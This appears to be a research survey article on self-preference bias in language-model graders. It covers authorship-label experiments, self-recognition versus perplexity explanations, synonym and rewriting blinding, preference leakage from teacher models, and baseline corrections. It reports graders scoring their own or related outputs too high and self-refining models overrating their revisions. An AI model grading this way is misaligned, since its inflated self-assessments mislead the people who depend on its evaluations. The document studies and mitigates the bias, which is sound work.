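| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
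| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten graders scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The first six in the table raised scores under "own" and lowered them under "other". Claude and DeepSeek raised scores under "own", but their scores under "other" did not change significantly. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under "other". Llama lowered scores under both labels, but more under "other".

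Averaged over the ten graders, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "another model" label lowered them by 0.28, so the penalty for "another model" accounts for about two thirds of the total effect. Deleting "your own" from a prompt but leaving "another model's" would remove Claude's bias but none of GPT-5.5's. A grader's blind gap is also a poor predictor of its response to labels. Grok and the smaller Qwen model scored their own selections below other models' in blind grading, yet both favoured whatever was labelled "own".

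The second label mentions a language model, but the first label and the blind prompt do not, which leaves some doubt about the cause of the penalty. Some graders may have marked the work down because the label presented it as machine-made, in line with the preference for human authors in other label experiments. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would have helped to show whether graders were penalizing machine-made work or work that wasn't their own.

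Chae and colleagues suggest that graders treat work differently when a label marks it as their own or when they recognise it as their own. Their experiments test only the effect of the label.

### From story ingredients to research proposals

Lists of story ingredients are unusual to grade, so Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with full research proposals. The ten models each wrote three proposals on each of three topics, 90 in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the graders, rewrote them in a uniform style. The graders first scored the proposals blind on scales from 1 to 10. The experimenters then formed 85 pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at most half a point, and had the graders score them again under both labels.

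| Quality | Effect of the "own" label | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | +0.196 | below 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | below 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

The true source again had no significant effect. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall label effect was about a third as large as for the story selections. Graders rated proposals labeled as their own more novel and exciting, but less feasible. Graders may treat novelty and feasibility as opposites, but the experiment does not test this. The feasibility result is the weakest of the four significant ones, but it means that a developer can't assume an "own" label raises every score, and that an overall score may hide shifts in opposite directions.

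Chae and colleagues did not check their story rubric against human judgement. This matters little for the label effect, because the same grader applied the same rubric to the same selection under both labels. It matters more for the blind experiment, where a selection counts as "good" only because the ten graders scored it highly.

Both tasks were in English, and grading them was largely a matter of taste. Chae and colleagues did not test whether the labels would shift grades for mathematics or code, where a grader can check the answer. Many real grader prompts also do not identify who wrote the answer, so this particular bias cannot affect their grades. The study did not test subtler cues, such as a recognisable style or the layout of an interface.

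### When a model reviews its own draft

Such labels can easily appear in pipelines where a model reviews its own work. In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises it, revises it and repeats. A request for criticism that begins "Here is your draft" labels the draft as the model's own. That label could raise a mediocre draft's score above the threshold for ending revision.

Chae and colleagues connect their result to *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which found that models increasingly overrate their own work as they refine it. In one test, GPT-4 translated from Yoruba to English and revised its translations ten times. On a 25-point scale, its scores were 8.1 points higher than a human rater's at the start and 14.6 points higher after the tenth round, while the human rater found no measurable improvement. The comparison relies on one graduate student's ratings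 of 50 examples, and it doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. The pipeline accepted a revision only if GPT-4 scored it higher than the previous version, so scoring errors in a revision's favour would accumulate even if the grader had no self-preference.

More direct tests of how a label affects a review have had mixed results. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models corrections that a program had confirmed as valid, such as adding a required word. Two models accepted 44.3% of the corrections when the prompt described the draft as their own and 43.5% when it described the draft as another model's. With only 35 corrections to 11 drafts, the test could have missed a difference of several points. In a larger test with 85 drafts, models that had actually written the draft rejected 15.3% of valid corrections,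 compared with 20.4% for models that had not, but this difference was not significant either. Authorship may have mattered less here than it did for story ingredients because such simple rules leave little room for taste.

Labels can also push a model away from its own answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied debates in which copies of the same model see their own previous answer and a peer's, then answer again. Labelling the answers moved the models towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On medical questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. A debater may treat a peer's disagreement as evidence that it has made a mistake, whereas a grader scoring one selection has no rival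 answer to defer to. The direction of the bias depends on the task, but the developer can remove the label in both cases.

Removing the words "your draft" is not enough if the draft stays in the conversation where the model wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that stating who wrote a piece of code typically moved ratings by less than 0.5 points out of 10, but ratings became much more favourable when the code appeared as the model's own earlier turn. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. For 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Tsui attributes the gap to where the text appears in the conversation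 and does not claim that authorship causes it. When errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected were moved to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A developer can avoid both the label and the conversational cue by starting a new call that contains the draft and the task but not the drafting history. In *CoWriter (2026)*, a system for writing with a language model, the reviewer reads the current document and the writing goal but has no access to the chat. The prompt should call the text "the draft", without "your" or "another model's". Developers usually blind a prompt by searching for model names, which won't find these phrases. Asking the grader to be neutral is a poor substitute. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, that instruction reduced the share of judgements favouring the model's assigned identity only from 65.6% to 64.9%.

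The gain from a new call may be modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. He scored each type of review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors. Review in a new session scored 28.6% and review in the original session 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. A second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%. Song excluded one of the original-session runs because he could not verify its records, and including it would have made the difference between the first two scores significant.

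A different model can also serve as the reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same material to GPT-5.4 and found that it did not significantly outperform Claude in a new session. But the two models found partly different errors. One review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude, though the pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. The second reviewer's prompt should still not say that another model wrote the draft, even though this is true, because that label lowered the scores given by eight of the ten graders tested by Chae and colleagues.

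## Recognising an author after the name is removed

Deleting names and starting a new call doesn't change the text, which the grader may have written. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that graders favour their own work because they recognise it, even with no name attached. If that is right, blinding also has to disguise the writing. Another explanation is that graders favour any text they can easily predict, and their own text is the easiest to predict.

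### Do graders recognise their own text?

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's recognition accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same linear relationship.

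Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. They checked whether training had made the summaries better, and found that graders slightly preferred the summaries from before training. But a model that can't tell which text it wrote may just pick the one it rates higher. Its answers about authorship and quality would then agree even if it recognised nothing.

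St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models asked which text they wrote often choose the one they prefer. They asked about authorship and quality in nearly identical prompts. For pairs of texts, a model's preference for its own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it seemed to recognise that text, depending on the task. Models were very accurate when the other text came from a much weaker model, but fell below chance when it came from a stronger one. Most models still showed some real recognition, scoring above chance against models with the same public rating.

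St. Amand and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, to identify text by Alibaba's Qwen3 30B as its own. When used as a grader, the trained model ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average than before. This is better evidence than a correlation that identifying text as its own causes a model to favour it. However, the effects of such training were largest when the training prompts resembled the grading task, so the model may have learned to pick Qwen's text whatever the question.

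Models that haven't been trained to recognise an author are often poor at it, especially when they see only one text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a given text, and the majority rarely answered "yes".

### Favouring predictable text

A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model:

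perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | prompt, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Predictable text has low perplexity. A model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this could explain self-preference. They had eight models grade pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point difference was the largest self-preference among the eight graders.

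For most of the open models, lower perplexity raised an answer's chance of winning more than it did with human voters. The relationship was about the same whether or not the grader had written one of the answers, as one would expect if graders respond to an answer's predictability regardless of who wrote it. However, Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the grader with the most self-preference.

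A later experiment suggests that predictability explains much but not all of the effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families grade one another's answers, with no model grading its own. Answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in the same family than from the other graders. Graders assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in same-family answers as to tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They do not claim that predictability caused that share of the effect, and they measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

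In other comparisons, predictability also does not fully explain graders' preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the outputs each grader found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference.

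Under either explanation the bias comes from the wording, so changing the wording might help.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, each about a passage of roughly 4,200 words. Five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-V3, each chose one of four options and gave a short reason. The same models then graded pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The grader saw the passage, the question and both answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them. Mahbub and Feng showed each pair in both orders and dropped it if the verdict changed.

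Self-preference counts as harmful when a grader picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. The three larger models were better graders overall, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, when its true rate was 66%. Some of this may be due to difficulty with the questions rather than favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that graders chose other models' wrong answers about as often as their own.

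In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each grader which answer it had written. In about 6,700 cases where the grader's own answer was wrong, claiming that answer correlated strongly with preferring it (0.63). But a grader may also claim an answer because it agrees with the conclusion. A grader that chose option B when it answered the question can reasonably guess that the answer defending B is its own.

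In the first intervention, a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced only two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms, avoiding common function words and words from the question. Both recognition and harmful self-preference fell. The table shows the results for four additional graders. The recognition figures cover all cases, while the preference figures cover only cases where the grader's own answer was wrong.

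| Grader | Recognised its own answer: before → after | Preferred its own wrong answer: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 73.2% → 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 71.2% → 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 71.7% → 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 36.1% |

The improvement is modest, and three of the four graders still preferred their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral's results fit the recognition hypothesis poorly. Mistral hardly ever identified its own answers, yet it preferred its own wrong ones more often than any other grader in the table, and its preference also fell the most.

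A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse, and a fair grader would then be right to prefer it less. Mahbub and Feng ran three checks for this:

- Models that had written neither answer graded the same pairs before and after the change. Their preferences moved much less than those of the model whose answer had been altered.
- OpenAI's o3, standing in for a human rater, found little difference in quality.
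- Thirty hired annotators compared 500 answers with their altered versions, without knowing which was which. Five people judged each pair, and their 2,500 judgements showed no significant difference.

The first check is the most convincing because it uses the same texts and changes only who grades them. Damage to the texts' quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect. But the check can't separate the effect of recognition from that of predictability. An unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, and probably has less effect on a model that already found the original wording less natural. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on this kind of difference in perplexity.

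The synonyms can also lead a grader to the wrong verdict when its own answer is the right one, because they make that answer less attractive to it. Across all cases, whether the grader's own answer was right or wrong, accuracy rose for six of the nine graders. It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick, two of the three larger models whose self-preference had prompted the intervention.

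### Paraphrasing the rival answer

Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased when Mahbub and Feng had the grader paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's own words. They tried this because replacing two words had helped, and they expected removing the difference in style altogether to help more.

The proposed explanation is that the grader favours answers that match its own beliefs. Suppose the grader chose option B and the other model correctly chose option C. Before the paraphrase, the grader can go by the style of the two answers or by their content. Afterwards, the styles match and the answers differ only in which option they defend. The grader picks the answer defending B because it still judges B to be correct, and it can pick that answer for the same reason when asked which one it wrote.

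The result is also hard to explain by predictability alone. Paraphrasing should have made the rival answer more predictable to the grader and so more likely to be chosen, but the grader chose it less often. However, paraphrasing may have made the answer worse. The checks described above covered the synonym replacements, and a paraphrase changes far more of the text. If the grader misinterpreted the correct argument, it may have paraphrased it badly.

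To test whether style or belief has more influence, Mahbub and Feng took cases in which the grader had been wrong and swapped the explanations. In the example above, the grader would see option B with an explanation written by the other model, and option C with one it had written itself. After the swap, the three stronger models chose the correct option more often, even though it contradicted their original choice, while the two weaker models chose it less often.

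Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognise their own writing and favour it even over their own opinion. Persuasiveness could explain the result more simply. Stronger models probably write more convincing explanations, so the swap gives the correct option a better argument when the grader is strong and a worse one when the grader is weak. A fair grader that was open to persuasion would show the same pattern. Mahbub and Feng say they did not control for persuasiveness, so the crossed test is weak evidence about recognition.

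Mahbub and Feng also repeated the rewriting experiment with computer programs. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B compared their own faulty solutions with correct ones from six other models. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, rewrote the faulty programs in a different coding style but left the comments unchanged. They ran the new versions on the test cases and discarded the 2% whose output had changed. Running tests is a much firmer check on quality than is possible for prose.

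Accuracy rose or stayed the same in all twelve combinations of grader and rival. Llama 3.3's accuracy against GPT-4o rose from 39% to 50%, while Llama 3.1's stayed at 37%. Judging by the percentages, each combination probably contained a few dozen programs at most, so the individual changes are uncertain. The changes in accuracy also don't correspond closely to changes in recognition. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, but its recognition of its own programs stayed at about 14%. Changing the style seems to help, but perhaps not because it hides the author.

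### Rewriting as a form of blinding

Mahbub and Feng altered only one answer in each pair, but a developer using rewriting would normally treat both answers alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Beyond the Surface*, using a third model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite both answers in the same style.

Chen and colleagues measured bias as the win rate a grader gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave those answers. Rewriting all the answers in an "attractive" style reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and a "humorous" style reduced Qwen2.5 7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. The larger models in the same families started at 3.3 and 2.0 points and fell to 1.4 and 1.2. Style therefore explains much of the small models' bias, but using a larger grader reduced bias more than rewriting did.

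Rewriting takes one extra model call per answer, and the developer can then reuse the rewritten version in every comparison. More seriously, rewriting may change what the grader is supposed to assess. In the bleach example, a humorous version of answer A might soften the warning about lung damage, and a tidier version of answer B might lose the compliments that made it a poor answer. If tone and brevity are among the criteria, rewriting both answers in one style removes the differences the grader needs to score.

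Checks on meaning can miss changes to individual details in a rewritten answer. Chen and colleagues converted the original and rewritten answers into numerical representations of their meaning and found that the two sets largely overlapped. The overlap shows that the topic and general content survived, but this method would be unlikely to detect one missing warning or one altered dose in a long answer.

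A developer can test a rewriting method on a small sample, using Mahbub and Feng's comparison between a grader's own answers and other models' answers. A good rewrite changes the verdicts of a grader that wrote one of the answers but hardly affects those of other graders. If graders that wrote neither answer also change their verdicts, the rewriting has probably changed the quality of the text. The rewriting model should be neither the grader nor one of the models that wrote the answers.

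Rewriting an answer cannot hide whether the grader agrees with it, because a faithful rewrite keeps the content. A grader that believes the capital of Australia is Sydney will mark "Sydney" as correct whatever the style or author. Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating self-preference would require separating the grader's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, which would defeat the purpose of using a grader. They suggest trying instead to keep the grader from relying too heavily on its existing beliefs. Reference answers and the results of running code can help because they give the grader outside evidence.

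Żatuchin makes a related point about an older experiment in which models chose between their own passages and passages from a search. A model's own passage repeats information the model has already learned, so the experiment can't separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text that matches that information. He detected no extra preference for a model's own text in the descriptions he reanalysed, but the human and the model had written those from the same facts, so few factual differences could affect the grading.

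Mahbub and Feng also recommend not letting a model grade its own answers, or taking a majority vote among several graders. Either is simpler than rewriting the answers and leaves them intact. But a different grader only helps if it is unrelated to the models it grades.

### Models trained on the grader's output

Many developers train a new model (the student) on answers written by an established one (the teacher). The student picks up some of the teacher's habits, and if the teacher later grades the student's answers, it may reward those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and tested for it in *Preference Leakage*.

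They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The students then competed in pairs, with their teachers as the graders. Li and colleagues calculated a preference leakage score for each pair of teachers i and j:

score = ½ × [(WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i)]

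WR(i,j) is the win rate that teacher j gives to teacher i's student, and AVG(i,j) is the average of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). Suppose each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and each teacher's win rate for its own student is 20% higher than that in relative terms, so the score is 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9% respectively. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so the effect does not appear with every pair of teachers. The score can also miss a bias that both teachers share. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same habits, each will reward the other's student as much as its own.

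The closeness of the relationship matters. Li and colleagues varied it using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the grader's answers | 19.3% with the same prompts; 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
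| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. The training method made a large difference. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from.

The graders did no better than guessing at identifying their own students' answers. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when asked whether a student of theirs had written a given answer, and 30% to 52% of the time when choosing between two answers. Yet BERT, a much smaller and older language model trained as a classifier, identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. The students' answers therefore contained clear traces of their teachers. The graders rewarded their own students' answers despite failing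 to identify them, which is good evidence that a grader can favour related text without recognising its author.

Rewriting had mixed results here too. Having another model remove stylistic features cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it almost as much. For Llama and Gemini students, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used human votes on comparisons that included models trained on GPT-4's answers. They calculated how often the grader wrongly chose the related model minus how often it wrongly rejected it. Paraphrasing slightly increased this difference, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Measuring the grader's bias on a separate set of examples and correcting its scores reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

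Deleting names can't help with preference leakage, because the grader and the author are related through their training history. Showing the names might not reveal the relationship either, since a reader can't learn from the name "Mistral 7B" that GPT-4o wrote its training data. A developer needs to know where the training data came from, and most companies don't disclose this. Without that information, the best available check is to compare verdicts from graders in several model families. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with all four equally represented.

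## How much measured self-preference is real

A grader may often pick its own answers because it is biased, because it writes better answers than other models, or because it grades some questions badly no matter which model answered them. A measurement that doesn't account for the last two explanations will usually overstate self-preference. A developer who uses it to test blinding or a rubric may then conclude that the change removed a bias that never existed.

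### Better answers and hard questions

In the invented example below, a grader compares its own answers with a rival's on 150 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct. The grader's own answer is wrong on 50 of the questions. For those 50, the experimenter repeats the comparison, replacing the grader's answer with a third model's wrong answer.

| First answer | Second answer | Questions | Grader picks the first | Grader picks the second |
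| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own, correct | Rival's, wrong | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Its own, wrong | Rival's, correct | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Third model's, wrong | Rival's, correct | The same 50 | 18 | 32 |

The grader picks its own answer 110 times out of 150, but 90 of those verdicts are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) calls a correct preference for the grader's own answer legitimate self-preference, as opposed to the harmful kind. The study used mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where an answer key or a test program can show which answer is better. Much of the self-preference it found in capable models was legitimate.

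Authorship can explain only two of the 20 wrong verdicts in the second row, where the grader chose its own wrong answer 40% of the time. In the third row, where the grader wrote neither answer, it still picks the wrong one 18 times. These 50 questions are the ones the grader couldn't answer, so it will often be unable to tell which answer is right. Choosing at random, it would pick its own wrong answer half the time.

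Graders distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones much better when the prompt includes the correct answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), graders without it rated correct answers 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32 on a five-point scale. With it, the ratings were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled.

### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg and colleagues use the comparison in the third row as a control, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. Let s(a, b) be the probability that the grader picks answer a over answer b, averaged over both orders. The usual measure of harmful self-preference and the adjusted one are then:

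raw = mean of s(own, reference)

adjusted = mean of [s(own, reference) − s(stand-in, reference)]

The reference is the better answer, written by another model or a person. The stand-in is a third model's answer that also loses to the reference. If several models failed the same question, all their answers serve as stand-ins. In the invented example, the raw figure is 20/50 = 40% and the baseline is 18/50 = 36%, a difference of 4 percentage points.

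Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 evaluation pairs, using the designs of four earlier studies. The table gives simple averages of their results for each task, counting each grader on each dataset as one result.

| Task | Results | Raw | Adjusted, in points | Results still significantly above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 11 | 39.4% | 2.0 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 11 | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 |
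| Programming | 11 | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 |
| Following instructions | 8 | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 |

The paper gives conflicting values for its central figure, the share of measured self-preference that is real. According to the abstract, 51% of the examples in previous findings remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of total self-preference. But according to the conclusion, only 10.4% of self-preference exceeds the baseline. The plain-language summary published with the conference version is consistent with the conclusion, stating that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

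The conclusion is right. The simple average across all 54 results falls from 39.5% to 2.9 points, which could not happen if nine tenths of the effect had survived. The 51% is compatible with this because self-preference remains significant in 28 of the 54 results but is usually much smaller than the raw figure.

The self-preference that remains after adjusting for the baseline is concentrated in the larger models. On general knowledge, the adjusted figure was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.3 for Qwen2.5 72B, but only 2.8 for Qwen2.5 3B. The adjustment also changes which graders look worst. On programming, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest raw figures (25.8%) but the highest adjusted one (10.3 points). However, strong models fail few questions, so their samples are small. The paper lists only 50 failed general-knowledge questions for Qwen2.5 72B.

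### The synonym experiment reconsidered

One of the four designs was the reading-comprehension test in which Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a grader's answer with synonyms. Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to three of the graders, using the original answers.

| Grader | Picked its own wrong answer | Picked a stand-in's wrong answer | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
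| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

The two small graders chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own, so they had no harmful self-preference for blinding to remove. Scout had some, but a method that acts only on self-preference could lower its 35.3% by at most about 6.5 points.

In the synonym results, the drop of 3 to 7 points in the four additional graders seems small compared with their starting rates, but it could be a large part of their real bias. The share is unknown without the baseline for those graders.

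### What the baseline can get wrong

The baseline assumes that the stand-in's answer is about as hard to reject as the grader's own. This seems reasonable overall, since the graders' win rates and those of their stand-ins had a correlation of 0.85, and leaving out stand-ins from the grader's own family changed little. The news summaries are an exception, because GPT-4's stand-ins there were newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and the human-written summary counted as better by definition. If the newer models wrote better summaries, GPT-4 had good reason to choose them more often than its own, and the adjusted figure of about −20 points hides any self-preference it had.

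A grader may also choose its own response more often because it believes the answer. For example, it may have answered B when the stand-in answered D. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a version that kept only stand-ins with the same wrong answer as the grader. Eight of the eleven graders then showed no self-preference on average across mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own response by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. Since both responses reached the same wrong answer, these three graders must have responded to something in the explanation or wording.

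Translation, truthfulness and instruction-following have no answer key, so three other models decide which answer is better. Any mistakes these models share affect the adjusted figures for those tasks.

### Comparing the grader with a panel

The three-model verdict, from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, comes from Chen and colleagues, who use it as a control in its own right. They model a grader as picking its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the grader's bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An unbiased panel would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ), so subtracting the panel's win rate from the grader's isolates the effect of b.

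Qwen2.5 72B may have underrated its own answers when comparing them with Llama 3.1 70B's. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' grades would have suggested a slight self-preference.

The method assumes that the panel's own biases are small or cancel out. Chen and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with people's on 100 pairs of answers. The overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, but the panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the pairs (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43). Roytburg and colleagues found kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 between the panel's members. If the models agree with each other more than they agree with people, they probably share some biases, and averaging their verdicts won't remove those.

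A panel also does nothing about a grader that can't do the task. Both papers tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes against Llama 3.1 70B on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval:

| Grader | Win rate for own answers minus panel's | Raw preference for own worse answer | Adjusted by the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.6 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

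Chen and colleagues concluded from results like those in the first column that larger models are less biased. But the smallest model chose almost at random, and a grader that does so gives its own answers about half the wins. If the panel gives those answers 8%, the difference is 42 points without any favouritism. After the baseline adjustment, the order reverses and only the two larger models show self-preference. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the panel comparison covers every question and the others cover only those where the panel preferred Llama's answer. Even so, a developer who chose a larger grader because of the first column would get better grading but not necessarily less self-preference.

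The panel score also shrinks when one answer is much better than the other. In the formula, a bias of b = 0.5 raises the win rate by 12 points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but by only 2 points when δ = 3. Two graders with the same bias can therefore get very different scores if their rivals differ in strength. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing answers of equal quality.

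### Eight graders, the same medical answers

In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, the other seven graders served as the panel. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26) on the full set of 620 clinical questions and 0.53 to 0.62 places on simulated consultations with patients. The graders included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the effect is not confined to the small, older models in the experiments above.

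Poor grading can distort this measure too. A grader that ranked eight answers at random would rank its own 4.5th on average. It would appear to favour itself by 2.5 places if the other graders ranked its answer seventh, or to be harsh on itself by the same amount if they ranked it second. On the clinical questions, all eight graders favoured their own answers, including the graders whose answers were strong, so random error can't be the main cause.

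The effect of belief is harder to rule out, because a model with a false belief that a treatment works will recommend it when answering and approve of it when grading. A test like the one with identical wrong answers would help separate belief from self-preference, but it requires answers with known errors.

### Regression against human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use people as the reference. Nine models answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers, and then graded all of them on six qualities. Three trained annotators scored each answer on the same scales. The regression is:

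grader's score = α + δ_j + β_j S + γ_j · own + λ · family + η_d + error

S is the average human score. For each grader j, δ_j measures how lenient it is and β_j measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. γ_j is the bonus it gives its own answers, λ is the bonus for other models in its family, and η_d adjusts for the quality being scored. If β_j = 0.8, γ_j = 0.25 and the other coefficients are zero, an answer that people score at 0.5 would get 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the grader wrote it.

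Two graders that gave nearly everything the same score distorted the regression by Chae and colleagues. The slope β_j avoids this distortion because it is low for such graders.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families. The favoured answers gained only around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could decide which of them ranked higher.

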